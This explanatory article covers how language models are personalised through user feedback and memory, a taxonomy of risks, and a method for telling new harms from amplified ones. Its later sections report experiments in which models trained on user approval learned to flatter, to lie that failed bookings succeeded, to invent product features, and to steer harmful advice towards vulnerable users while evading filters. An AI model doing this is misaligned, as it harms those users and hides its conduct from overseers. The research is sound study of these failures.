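# Risks to individuals and society from personalising language models to user feedback

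## How a language model is adapted to one user

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word from the words before it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Personalisation means adapting a model's outputs to one person, using their ratings, stated preferences, past conversations, or traits the system has inferred. Two people who ask a personalised assistant the same question may therefore get different answers. Researchers have linked personalisation to many possible harms, including dependence and political polarisation. The likelihood of each harm depends partly on the technique, because techniques differ in what data they collect and how much of it the user can see.

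### The shared default

Developers first train a model on a large body of text, which makes it good at continuing text but not especially good at answering questions. They then tune it on human judgements. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A typical record has the form "output A is preferred to output B for prompt P" (Gârbacea, 2026, *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*). Developers use these records to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers by predicting which ones people will prefer. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring answers more likely.

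Most reward models rest on a simple formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

The reward model's score does not depend on who the rater is. In Gârbacea's example, 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful caveats. A reward model fitted to their pooled choices scores the direct answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, and tuning then pushes the language model towards directness for everyone, including the 40%. The difference would be the same if every rater chose the direct answer six times in ten, so the scores do not show whether raters disagree with one another. Direct preference optimisation, a common alternative that skips the separate reward model, has the same limitation. According to *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), both methods mainly capture the preferences of a population and not those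 of an individual.

The group of people who provide the feedback is also small. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) found in *Personalisation within bounds* that projects typically relied on fewer than 100 crowdworkers, and that five contractors supplied half of the data in one project. They describe the resulting models as implicitly personalised to the raters and to the guidelines the raters worked under. Gârbacea (2026) refers to a few thousand annotators for models that billions of people use.

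### Adding the user to the formula

A language model assigns a probability to a text by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each conditional on the words before it, written p(next word | text so far). In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) define personalised alignment as making these probabilities conditional on the user as well, written p(next word | text so far, user). Their definition excludes cases where a person simply chooses the ready-made model that suits them.

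A language model can be adapted to one user in two ways. The first is to add information about the user as text before the question, while using the same weights for everyone. The second is to change the weights themselves for each user. *YNTP-100* (2025), a benchmark built with 100 participants, makes the same distinction between methods that keep the model frozen and those that update its parameters.

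The 2023 taxonomy by Kirk and colleagues separates adaptation to a user's communication preferences (length, formality, technicality), to knowledge about the user, and to the user's values or ideology. A model that keeps its answers short for someone has adapted its style, and one that leaves meat out of a vegetarian's meal plan has used knowledge. Knowledge and values are harder to separate. A user may attend a particular church, which is a fact about them, but a model that answers a question about abortion differently because of it has adapted to values, whether or not anyone intended this.

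Personalisation should let users get what they want with fewer prompts and give them answers that better fit their expertise and circumstances. People stand to gain most if the shared default model serves their dialect, culture or disability badly. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% over non-personalised baselines on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised writing and classification tasks, though a benchmark score does not show that users are better off.

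### Four technical routes

The simplest way to adapt a model to one user is a written instruction. The user types a few sentences ("I am a nurse. Keep answers brief.") and the system adds them to each new conversation.

A user profile works in the same way, but the user need not write it. It is a stored description of the user that the system gives to the model along with the question, and the provider may compile it from past behaviour. The main constraint is the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. A long history has to be summarised to fit, which loses some detail. Gârbacea adds that prompts steer a model's surface behaviour well but do not easily change how it reasons.

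Memory solves part of the space problem. The system stores details from past conversations, searches them when a new question comes in, and places only the relevant items in the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. The search often converts each stored item and the new question into lists of numbers, then picks the items whose numbers are closest to the question's. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the quality of the search limits this method, since the model cannot use a fact that the search failed to fetch.

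The last route is to train on the user's feedback. A developer can fit a reward model to one user's choices and tune the language model against it, or adjust a small set of additional weights for each user. This is difficult because one person supplies very few comparisons. Gârbacea describes one remedy, which splits the reward into a component shared by all users and a smaller one specific to the individual, so that the individual's data need only account for the difference. *PersRM-R1* (2025) instead generates additional training examples from a user's few samples and trains the reward model to reason about the person's traits before it gives a score. Individual reward models are feasible, at least in research. Kirk and colleagues point to an earlier system that trained them, although its purpose was to write statements that a group could agree on.

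Newer methods do without ratings altogether. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) takes the case of a user who complains, "I said YES or NO only." The method goes back to the model's original answer and computes, for each word in it,

log p(word | request, complaint, answer so far) − log p(word | request, answer so far).

Words that the model considers less likely after seeing a user's complaint get a negative value, and training makes the model less likely to produce them next time. The complaint therefore changes the model's weights even though the user hasn't rated anything.

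| Route | Data it needs | Signal | Who can inspect the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | A few sentences from the user | Explicit | The user, in full |
| Profile in the prompt | The user's own description, or a summary of past behaviour | Either | The provider, and the user if the product displays it |
| Retrieved memory | Past chats, and sometimes files or email | Mostly implicit | The provider, and the user for whatever the product displays |
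| Per-user reward model or weights | Ratings, or many reactions to answers | Either | Nobody can read it directly; developers can test how it behaves |

### Ratings and reactions

User feedback is the information a system gets from a user's behaviour. It is explicit when the user rates an answer or states a preference, and implicit when the system infers it from what the user writes, accepts or abandons. Implicit feedback is plentiful. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) classified the messages in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and found that in 26.51% of users' messages, the user retried a request and gave some feedback on the previous answer.

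Such messages are only indirect evidence. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which steers a frozen model using one person's feedback history, treats the user's satisfaction as a quantity that no algorithm can observe. It assumes only that when users correct an answer, the next answer satisfies them more on average. The assumption can fail in a given conversation because the model may misread the correction, the user may be moving on to the next part of the task, or the user's goals may have changed.

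The system in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) scores each answer through a crude reading of the user's next message. The score goes up if the user carries on without correcting anything or repeating a preference, and goes down if the user complains or repeats a preference. When the new message has little in common with the previous one (a similarity below 0.2), the system gives the score less weight, since the user has probably changed the subject. It then uses the scores to update a stored representation of the user, which has one part for lasting preferences and another for passing ones.

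Suppose Marta, a nurse, asks an assistant during her break how interest on a loan builds up. It replies with eight paragraphs and a formula, and she writes back, "Shorter please, and no maths." She gives no rating and does not ask the assistant to remember anything, but the memory system stores the line "Prefers short answers without calculations." Two weeks later, at home with plenty of time, she asks which of two loans is cheaper. The system retrieves the line and adds it to the prompt, and the model names one loan in two sentences, without the working. Seeing the working would have helped her, because it relied on an assumption about early repayment that does not hold for her. Not knowing that a longer answer was available, Marta thanks the assistant. A scoring rule like the one above would count her thanks as a sign that the stored preference is right.

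Each step in Marta's case is reasonable on its own, but the system wrongly treats a remark about one moment as a lasting fact about her, and her later behaviour gives it no reason to revise that conclusion. A system that trains on reactions like hers has a further problem, because a response can please a user without serving their interests.

### What the main assistants do now

When ChatGPT's memory launched in April 2024, it was a list of details that ChatGPT saved during conversations, including any that users asked it to add. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats, and in June 2026 it released a much-expanded version. OpenAI's announcement of that version, *Dreaming*, describes a process that combines many conversations into one current picture of the user and updates it over time, so that a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past one. In OpenAI's demonstration,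 ChatGPT answers a question about underwater flash equipment with a generic shopping list when it has no memory, but starts from the user's exact camera, housing and lights when it does.

Even with the older list, users seldom chose what was saved. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memory entries from the donated chat histories of 80 ChatGPT users and found explicit requests for only 84 of them, or 4%. They searched for trigger words such as "remember" and "store", so they would have missed requests worded differently. The true share may be somewhat higher than 4%, but explicit requests would be common only if the search had missed a great many of them.

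ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers. But OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* states that the summary may omit details, and that the list of sources under an answer may not show every factor that affected it.

Anthropic's Claude stores its memory as a set of topics, which it updates during the conversation whether or not the user asks it to remember something. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, users can read, edit or delete any topic. Memory is on by default for individual accounts, but business customers have to turn it on. On paid plans, Claude can also search past chats using retrieval.

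Google draws on the most data from outside the chat. Its Personal Intelligence feature, introduced in January 2026, lets Gemini use a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search data once the user connects those apps. Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, explains that one person's emails and photos often exceed a context window of a million tokens (words or pieces of words) by orders of magnitude, so a separate engine selects what to include. Gemini can also draw wrong inferences from this data. In the same paper's example, it might conclude from a receipt for heavy-metal concert tickets that the user likes the music, when the tickets were a present for a brother. Gemini also builds a memory from past chats, and Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* reports that paying users in the United States can view and rewrite a summary of it.

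All three companies describe a shared model that receives information about the user when it answers. None mentions a separate reward model or set of weights for each customer. These could exist, since the companies disclose little about training, but for now per-user training seems to be done mainly in research.

Where the companies mention training on users' data, they pool data from many users. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models when the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. Woodward (2026) writes in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that Google does not train directly on a user's inbox or photo library but does train on some prompts and responses, after taking steps to filter or obscure personal data. A message like Marta's can therefore both change what the assistant remembers about her and help set the default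 that every other user gets.

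## The eleven risks and how to tell new harms from amplified ones

Kirk and colleagues posted a taxonomy of the risks and benefits of personalised language models in 2023, when ChatGPT had no memory and the main assistants offered little personalisation. They published a revised version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2024. It lists six risks to individuals, five risks to society and nine benefits. Most of the risks appear beside a benefit that may come from the same feature.

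| Level | Risk | What could go wrong | Benefit beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Effort | Users do unpaid work when they rate and correct answers | Efficiency |
| Individual | Dependency | People use the model too much, or trust it without checking | Usefulness |
| Individual | Bias reinforcement | The model confirms what users already believe and narrows what they read | Respect for values |
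| Individual | Essentialism and profiling | The system sorts people into categories without their consent | User autonomy |
| Individual | Anthropomorphism | Users treat the model as human, confide in it or form unhealthy attachments | Empathy and companionship |
| Individual | Privacy | The provider holds more personal data, which can leak or be misused | None |
| Societal | Access disparities | People who cannot afford or reach the technology fall further behind | Inclusion and accessibility |
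| Societal | Polarisation | Groups drift into separate information worlds | Diversity and representation |
| Societal | Malicious use | People use the models for fraud, disinformation or manipulation | Democratisation and participation |
| Societal | Labour displacement | Automation takes over people's jobs | Labour productivity |
| Societal | Environmental harms | Training, storage and use consume more resources | None |

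The link is clearest for usefulness and dependency. A model that fits a person's needs gives them a reason to keep coming back, so the same improvement can make the model more useful and the person more dependent on it. Kirk and colleagues do not explain why they place malicious use beside democratisation. The reason may be that letting anyone adapt a model also lets fraudsters adapt it.

### How the list came about

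For the 2023 version, Kirk and colleagues started from two existing taxonomies, one of language models and one of algorithmic systems in general. They then read studies of training on human feedback, earlier personalised language software, and other technology such as social media and recommender systems (software that picks which posts, videos or products to show each person). They called the result a first version and planned to interview users, companies and policymakers. The 2024 version still relies on published work and reports no interviews. Most entries are therefore arguments by analogy, in which Kirk and colleagues reasoned that a personalised model could cause a harm already seen in a news feed or an ordinary chatbot.

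Kirk and colleagues do not rank the risks by probability or severity, because both depend on choices that developers had not yet made. They argue that profiling and privacy violations are more likely when a system infers a user's traits from conversation. Explicit ratings make selection bias worse, because the system learns only from answers the user has seen and rated, then produces more like them. In 2023 they also pointed out that some risks come from a system that works badly, such as one that makes false assumptions about its user, and others from a system that works "too well", which people may find hard to stop using.

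This is now less uncertain, because the main assistants build up memories of users without being asked. By Kirk and colleagues' reasoning, profiling and privacy therefore deserve more weight than they would in a system that relied on ratings.

The closest thing to a ranking of the risks is *Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Kirk, Hale and Vidgen, 2024), a press statement that the Oxford Internet Institute published on the same day as the journal article. It mentions dependence, anthropomorphism, privacy, the digital divide, polarisation and disinformation, but leaves out users' effort, profiling, job losses and energy use. It gives no estimates of likelihood or severity, so the selection may only reflect what Kirk, Hale and Vidgen expected to interest the public.

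### How individual harms add up

Kirk and colleagues treat the individual and societal risks as connected, because individual effects become societal ones when enough people experience them. In their example of bias, a person whose assistant keeps confirming a mistaken belief ends up with a poor understanding of the world, and if this happens to enough people, society becomes polarised.

Effects on individuals combine into societal risks in different ways. Energy use is the sum of what each user consumes, while polarisation depends on how beliefs differ between people. If a model pushed everyone towards the same mistaken belief, each person would be just as wrong, but they would agree with one another. Access disparities are also differences between people, so they can grow even if every user benefits. Labour displacement depends on what employers do when their staff become more productive.

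In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) describe societal harms as ones that people often feel indirectly and that need not come from a single incident. This makes them hard to investigate. A user can complain about a wrong answer, for example, but nobody can trace a country's polarisation to one answer.

### What changed between the two versions

The 2023 version had a risk called "Homogenisation and Bias Reinforcement", which the 2024 version shortens to "Bias Reinforcement". In 2023, Kirk and colleagues described three ways in which personalised models could make behaviour more uniform. People could become more like their own past selves, because the model keeps returning to what they liked before. They could become more like other users whom the system classes as similar. Or they could all drift towards the model's defaults, for example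 by writing in the same artificial style. The 2024 version only briefly mentions an individual's tastes narrowing over time. The drift towards defaults didn't fit well in a list of personalisation risks, since a model that treats everyone alike should cause more of it.

Neither version has a separate entry for sycophancy. Kirk and colleagues discuss it under bias reinforcement, where they distinguish selection bias from confirmation bias. Sycophancy belongs with confirmation bias, since a model that mirrors a user's assumptions seems to confirm them. The 2024 version also lists respect for values as a separate benefit, which was previously part of a broader benefit called utility. Respecting a user's values can be hard to distinguish from reinforcing their biases. A model that plans a wedding according to the user's religion respects their values, but it reinforces an error if it also agrees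 with their mistaken account of what marriage law requires.

The heading "Addiction and Over-reliance" became "Dependency", though the description underneath still covers both, which are different problems. Someone who asks a model one tax question a year and files whatever it says is over-reliant without being dependent. It is also possible to be dependent on a model without over-relying on it, for example by talking to it for six hours a day while doubting most of its facts. We can therefore learn little about one problem from an experiment on the other.

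The text on jobs changed the most. In 2023 Kirk and colleagues expected personalised models to affect mostly minimum-wage and routine jobs, and perhaps to reduce demand for crowdwork because users would supply the feedback themselves. By 2024 they thought higher-income office jobs might be more exposed, but the table in the 2024 version still lists minimum-wage, routine and crowdworker jobs.

### Precedents in two earlier taxonomies

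Kirk and colleagues started from a taxonomy of language model risks by Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), a group based mainly at the AI company DeepMind. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* described 21 risks in six areas: discrimination and toxicity; information hazards, such as leaks of private data; misinformation; malicious uses; human-computer interaction; and automation, access and the environment. Each risk was marked as "observed" or "anticipated". Over-reliance on human-like systems and the exploitation of users' trust were "anticipated" in 2021, when few chatbots ran on large language models.

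The other taxonomy covers algorithms of all kinds, including those that rank job applicants or recognise speech. Shelby and colleagues reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms described in them into five types. Representational harms are unjust portrayals of social groups. Allocative harms deprive people of resources or opportunities, and quality-of-service harms arise when a system works worse for some groups than for others. Interpersonal harms include loss of privacy and control, and societal harms affect areas such as politics, culture and the environment.

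In the 2023 version, Kirk and colleagues matched ten of their eleven risks to one or both of these taxonomies.

| Risk | Match in Weidinger and colleagues | Match in Shelby and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | None given | Quality of service: increased labour |
| Dependency | None given | None given |
| Bias reinforcement | Misinformation | Societal: information harms |
| Essentialism and profiling | None given | Representational: fixed social categories; interpersonal: loss of control |
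| Anthropomorphism | Human-computer interaction | None given |
| Privacy | Information hazards | Interpersonal: privacy violation |
| Access disparities | Unequal access through hardware, software or skills | Quality of service: lost benefits; societal: digital divides |
| Polarisation | Misinformation, which polarisation makes worse | Societal: information, cultural and political harms |
| Malicious use | Malicious uses | Societal: information harms; interpersonal: violence and reduced well-being |
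| Labour displacement | Inequality and job quality | Societal: technological unemployment |
| Environmental harms | Environmental harms | Societal: environmental harms |

Dependency also has precedents, although it is the gap in the table. Weidinger and colleagues warned that companies could use the thoughts and emotions people reveal in conversation to build "addictive applications". They cited evidence that online video recommendations induce excessive use, and suggested that chatbots might do the same. They also argued that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more hazardous than one that is right half the time, because people will rely on it more. All eleven risks therefore have a precedent in at least one of the two taxonomies.

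Personalisation could increase or reduce one of the matched harms, and the effect may differ between groups. Shelby and colleagues use "increased labour" for the extra work that some groups must do to make a system serve them, such as changing their accent for a speech recogniser. Kirk and colleagues match this harm to the effort of giving feedback. They also describe the benefit of efficiency as its opposite, since a model that understands someone's dialect saves them work.

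We also cannot tell from a precedent whether an ordinary language model already causes the harm. Shelby and colleagues' review includes the case of a father who learned of his daughter's pregnancy because a retailer's software had inferred it from her shopping. This is a clear precedent for profiling, but it involved no language model.

### Do personalised models combine the worst of both technologies?

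Kirk and colleagues suggest that personalised models may be "the worst of both these worlds" because they could reinforce individuals' biases on an unprecedented scale. The two worlds are AI systems such as language models and older personalised technology.

The claim could mean only that personalised models carry risks described in both literatures. This is plausible, but largely a result of the method. Kirk and colleagues gathered risks from both literatures, so their list was bound to contain both kinds.

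The combination could plausibly do more harm than either technology alone. A recommender system can only choose among existing content, whereas a language model can write something new for one reader, including a false claim, and defend it when the reader objects. If it also has a profile of the reader, it can choose the arguments that reader is likely to accept.

But some of the harms trade off against each other. A shared model may push millions of people towards the same opinions and prose. Personalisation should weaken that pressure while drawing people apart. It could make people more alike within groups and less alike between them, but it can hardly maximise both uniformity and division.

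The evidence on recommender systems is also mixed. Weidinger and colleagues cite studies in which these systems suggested increasingly extreme content, as well as counterexamples. Their own comparison between chatbots and recommender systems is more cautious. They think the resemblance would be strongest if developers optimised chatbots for the same metrics, in which case the training target would contribute to the problem as much as the user profile.

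To test the stronger claim, a researcher would need at least four groups of people, each using one of a standard chatbot, a personalised chatbot, a standard feed or a personalised feed. The claim would gain support if personalisation caused more harm in the chatbot than in the feed. Kirk and colleagues report no such test, so the claim is still a hypothesis.

### A rule for sorting the harms

Researchers can test whether personalisation makes a harm worse by asking a model the same questions with the user's own profile, with someone else's profile, and with no profile.

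The answers without a profile are the baseline. If the harm already occurs there and becomes more common with the user's own profile, personalisation amplifies it. If the rate stays the same, personalisation has no measured effect, and if the rate falls, personalisation reduces the harm. Answers with someone else's profile serve as a control, because any extra text in a prompt can change a model's answer.

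A new harm is one that can be defined only when the model treats users differently based on data about them, so it has no baseline rate. Charging one customer more than another is an example. A shop that charges everyone the same price cannot discriminate between customers in this way, even if it overcharges them all.

Suppose researchers write 1,000 questions that each contain a false claim, and count how often a model agrees with it. Here are four results they might get, with invented numbers:

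| No profile | Someone else's profile | Own profile | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 13% | 20% | Amplified, mainly by data about this user |
| 12% | 19% | 20% | Amplified, but almost any profile would do it |
| 12% | 12% | 13% | No measured effect |
| 12% | 12% | 7% | Reduced |

In the top row, agreement rises by 8 percentage points. Adding someone else's profile produces 1 point of that rise, and the other 7 depend on the profile being the user's own. In the second row, nearly all of the rise comes from having any profile in the prompt, regardless of whose it is. Deleting the user's data would help in both cases, but making the data more accurate would not, because the model would still agree with false claims.

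Whether a difference counts as measured depends on the size of the experiment. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n is the number of questions in each condition, the usual 95% margin of error on the difference is about

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

For 12% and 20% with 1,000 questions, the margin is 3.2 points, so a rise of 8 points is very unlikely to be chance. With 100 questions, the margin is about 10 points, and the same rise would count as no measured effect. The formula treats the answers as independent, but using the same questions in every condition, as here, usually narrows the margin. "No measured effect" therefore means little unless the experiment was large enough to detect an effect worth worrying about.

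Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a design like this to study sycophancy in 14 models. They generated 3,298 messages, each inviting a model to agree with a claim made by an invented person. Before the message, the model received a one-paragraph profile of that person, someone else's profile, or no profile. Some conditions added a long conversation, either personal or made up of unrelated questions about maths, science and coding. The unrelated conversation tested whether length alone made a difference. Every model received the same fixed text and wrote one answer, so the researchers could compare the conditions message by message.

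Another person's profile alone had little effect, but a long conversation with someone other than the user still made the models more likely to agree when they should not have, while the unrelated questions did not. This complicates the rule, because someone else's data may not always be a neutral control. Personal conversation may make a model more agreeable whoever it is about. A study that compared only the user's own history with another person's would subtract this effect and underestimate the harm, so it also needs a condition with no personal data.

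The same experiment shows why researchers should not call a harm new just because they never saw it without a profile. Without a profile, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% in one model to 47.88% in another. At a true rate of 0.18%, about one in six tests of 1,000 answers would find no cases. A researcher who then saw a few cases with a profile might think that personalisation had created the problem.

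Whether a harm counts as new also depends on how we define it. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants with memory, includes an error called memory-level sycophancy, in which a model affirms user memories that are not in its memory store. By that definition the error is new, since a model without a memory store cannot make it. But if a user tells such a model "as I said last week" and it accepts the claim, the user is misled in the same way. It seems better to define a harm by what happens to the person, which makes this one old. The harm to Marta, the nurse whose assistant left out the working on her loans, is old as well, because a model that knew nothing about her could also have given her too short an answer. Defined this way, few harms are strictly new, and most of the work is finding out how far personalisation amplifies the old ones.

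### Comparing with older personalised technology

A personalised assistant may be worse than a standard one but still better than what people used before, so we also need to compare it with older personalised technology such as news feeds and search engines.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40% of the political arguments a person reads in a standard assistant challenge their views, compared with 25% in a personalised assistant and 20% in their news feed. Personalisation has made the assistant narrower, so someone who switches from the standard version reads a smaller share of opposing arguments. But someone who gives up their news feed for the personalised assistant reads a larger share.

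The two comparisons can also lead to different conclusions about what is new. Treating people differently because of a stored profile is new compared with a language model that has no data about them, but online shops have long been able to show different prices to different people. Shelby and colleagues list such pricing among the causes of economic loss.

This comparison is harder to run than the one between profiles. Researchers can give an assistant the same question with and without a profile, but they cannot ask a news feed a question, so they have to compare the users of each product, for example on what they know, how they feel about their opponents or how much time they spend. People also choose their products, so those who prefer an assistant may already have differed from feed users. Assigning people to products at random would solve this problem if they kept to the product they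 were given.

### Where the rule fails

The three conditions work best for a harm that appears in a single answer, such as agreement with a false claim. Dependence can take months to develop, as the profile adapts to the user and the user adapts to the model. A test with a fixed profile and a single question cannot capture these changes.

The rule needs adjusting when the person harmed is not the user. In a personalised scam, the attacker uses the model and the profile describes the victim, so it makes sense to compare messages written with the victim's profile, with a stranger's profile and with no profile.

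The baseline isn't completely free of personalisation either, since the default model already reflects its raters' tastes. A user's question can also reveal their dialect, education or politics, and a model may adapt to these clues without a profile. Comparing answers with and without a profile would then understate the total effect of treating users differently.

The most serious failure concerns harms that appear only across a population. If ten facts are relevant to a policy dispute and a standard assistant accurately reports the same four to everyone, any two users have four facts in common. A personalised assistant could be just as accurate but tell half of its users four facts that favour the policy and the other half four that count against it. Two users on the same side would still share four facts, but two on opposite sides would share none, so the average across all pairs in a large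 population would fall from four to about two.

Every answer in this example is true, so a count of false statements would be zero in all three conditions. Under the rule, this would count as no measured effect, even though the users had lost half of their shared knowledge. To detect the loss, researchers would have to compare people with one another. They could give personalised assistants to some communities and standard ones to others, then test how much the members of each community know in common.

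## What happens when user approval is the training target

Users' ratings are usually a fair guide to what helps them. Ratings become a poor training target when people rate an answer before seeing its consequences, when they cannot tell that it is wrong, or when the model's answers change what they want. Marta had the first two problems when she thanked her assistant for choosing a loan. She had not yet seen the consequences and did not know the assumption behind the choice.

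### How ratings and benefit come apart

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between user approval and user benefit in a simulated shop. A chatbot could see the features of three products. The customer, played by another language model, could learn about them only by asking the chatbot, and then bought one product or nothing. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked a feature the customer needed scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible purchase scored 1.

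Researchers trained a shopping chatbot on ratings that customers gave at the end of each conversation. Satisfaction rose steadily, but the score for their purchases fell below zero, meaning the average customer would have done better to buy nothing. In one case the chatbot told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the options had 8K resolution, when none did. The customer could not check this before rating the conversation.

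There is also evidence from real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's assistant on Love reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to an answer. They built a reward model to predict these reactions and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

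| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users attach hearts to only about one message in a thousand, but training on these reactions made the assistant more cheerful with everyone. People often leave a heart as they finish a chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The version trained with the most weight on hearts began saying goodbye to users who had not finished. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing accurate answers from inaccurate ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals.

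Training can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency in the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that the tilt towards agreement comes from the reward and that optimisation only amplifies it. Suppose 55% of raters prefer an answer that agrees with a user's mistake. By the usual formula for reward models, agreement then scores ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, more than correction. Developers normally penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2/β). With β = 0.1, this multiplies the odds by about 7.4, so a model that agreed in 20% of such cases would then agree in 65%.

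Ratings may not be the only reason models tend to agree with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that human preference datasets favour agreement only weakly, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that preference data is not consistently more sycophantic than the example answers used in supervised training.

### One reward for everyone, or one for each user

Suppose 2% of users reward flattery at +1 and the other 98% penalise it at −0.2, while a plain answer earns 0 from everyone. If the model cannot tell users apart, flattery earns an average of

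0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × (−0.2) = −0.176,

and training removes it. If the model can tell them apart, it does best by flattering the 2% and nobody else, which earns an average of +0.02. A separate reward model for each user would lead to the same result, because 2% of those reward models would favour flattery.

Training on user approval can favour flattering a user even when it is uncertain whether that user likes flattery. Suppose flattery gains 1 point of approval from a user who likes it and loses 0.2 points from one who doesn't. Flattering a user then raises expected approval if the chance that they like it is more than one in six. Suppose also that 2% of users like flattery, and that half of them often ask for reassurance, compared with 4% of other users. About one in five of the users who often ask for reassurance then likes flattery, so training favours flattering all of them, including the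 four in five who dislike it.

Personalisation creates the harm below the same threshold. If fewer than one in six users reward flattery, a shared reward protects them, because the majority's objections outweigh their approval. The model flatters them only if it treats them differently from other users. If more than one in six reward flattery, a model that treats everyone alike will flatter everyone, and telling users apart would spare those who object.

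There is therefore a strong case that selective harm of this kind is new. Flattery and bad advice are old, but a model can target the people who will reward them only if it treats users differently. In the 2% example, a model that treated all users the same would flatter nobody.

Average scores don't show whether flattery is concentrated on a few users. A model that flatters 2% of its users every time has the same overall rate of flattery as one that flatters every user 2% of the time. The measured rate could even be zero if the test questions contain none of the cues that trigger the flattery.

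### The experiment with vulnerable users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training alone would produce such a strategy. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained open model from Meta. Other language models played the users and rated its answers from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained the model on both.

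One study trained a language model on ratings from simulated users in four settings: coaching on personal problems, booking tickets, advice on whether to try something risky, and political questions. At first, all of the simulated users gave ratings that the model could exploit. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging harmful habits, leaving out risks and agreeing with political views, however extreme. When the booking tool failed, the model told users that their booking had gone through, because they could not see the error and disliked hearing about one.

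The researchers then made only some of the coaching users vulnerable. Background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. It did so even when the notes did not mention gullibility, so it must have found other cues.

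A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share. But a user profile or a memory of past chats gives it information about the person whose approval it is trained to win. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to get worse if each user has separate model weights, though they did not test this.

"On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback" tests two remedies. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data made little difference, even when they made up three quarters of it. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions tested was clearly best. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead,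 which is harder to detect.

Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training, and no change when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Adding safety examples improved the scores but did not fix the coaching behaviour. A second model could detect the more obvious harm, but only in conversations like those used in training, which outsiders do not have.

The experiment shows that a model can learn through ordinary training to find and exploit a small group of users. It does not show how often this happens in real products, because the booking tool failed every time and the researchers designed the ratings to be exploitable. They argue that only a small fraction of real users would need to rate answers this way for a model to learn this behaviour. This is plausible, but the model must also recognise those users, and real people may not differ as clearly as the simulated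 ones did.

### What later experiments have added

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, repeated three of the settings with 11 models and made half of the users vulnerable. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated vulnerable users than others. Larger models showed a smaller gap in the coaching setting (the rank correlation between model size and this gap was −0.84), but a bigger one in the advice (0.81) and political (0.72) settings.

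To find out why, the researchers changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled the coaching one. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and harm. Larger models became safer, roughly as in the coaching setting, only after the researchers also described the vulnerable users' traits openly and removed differences in how the two groups wrote. Larger models seem to respond better to a clear warning that someone is vulnerable, but they also seem better at exploiting a hint in the person's writing. A personalised assistant's profile of a user could therefore serve as a warning or as a guide to whom to exploit.

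Safety training helped in the coaching setting. Two models without it became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, although chat models of their size did little or no harm. It was hard to tell in advance which models would become harmful. Several behaved well before training on user feedback and then diverged, and most of the seven safety benchmarks did not predict the outcome. A sycophancy benchmark predicted it well in the advice setting but not in the coaching one. These users were also all simulated, and the largest model had 14 billion weights, so the results may not apply to the much larger models behind commercial assistants.

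### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

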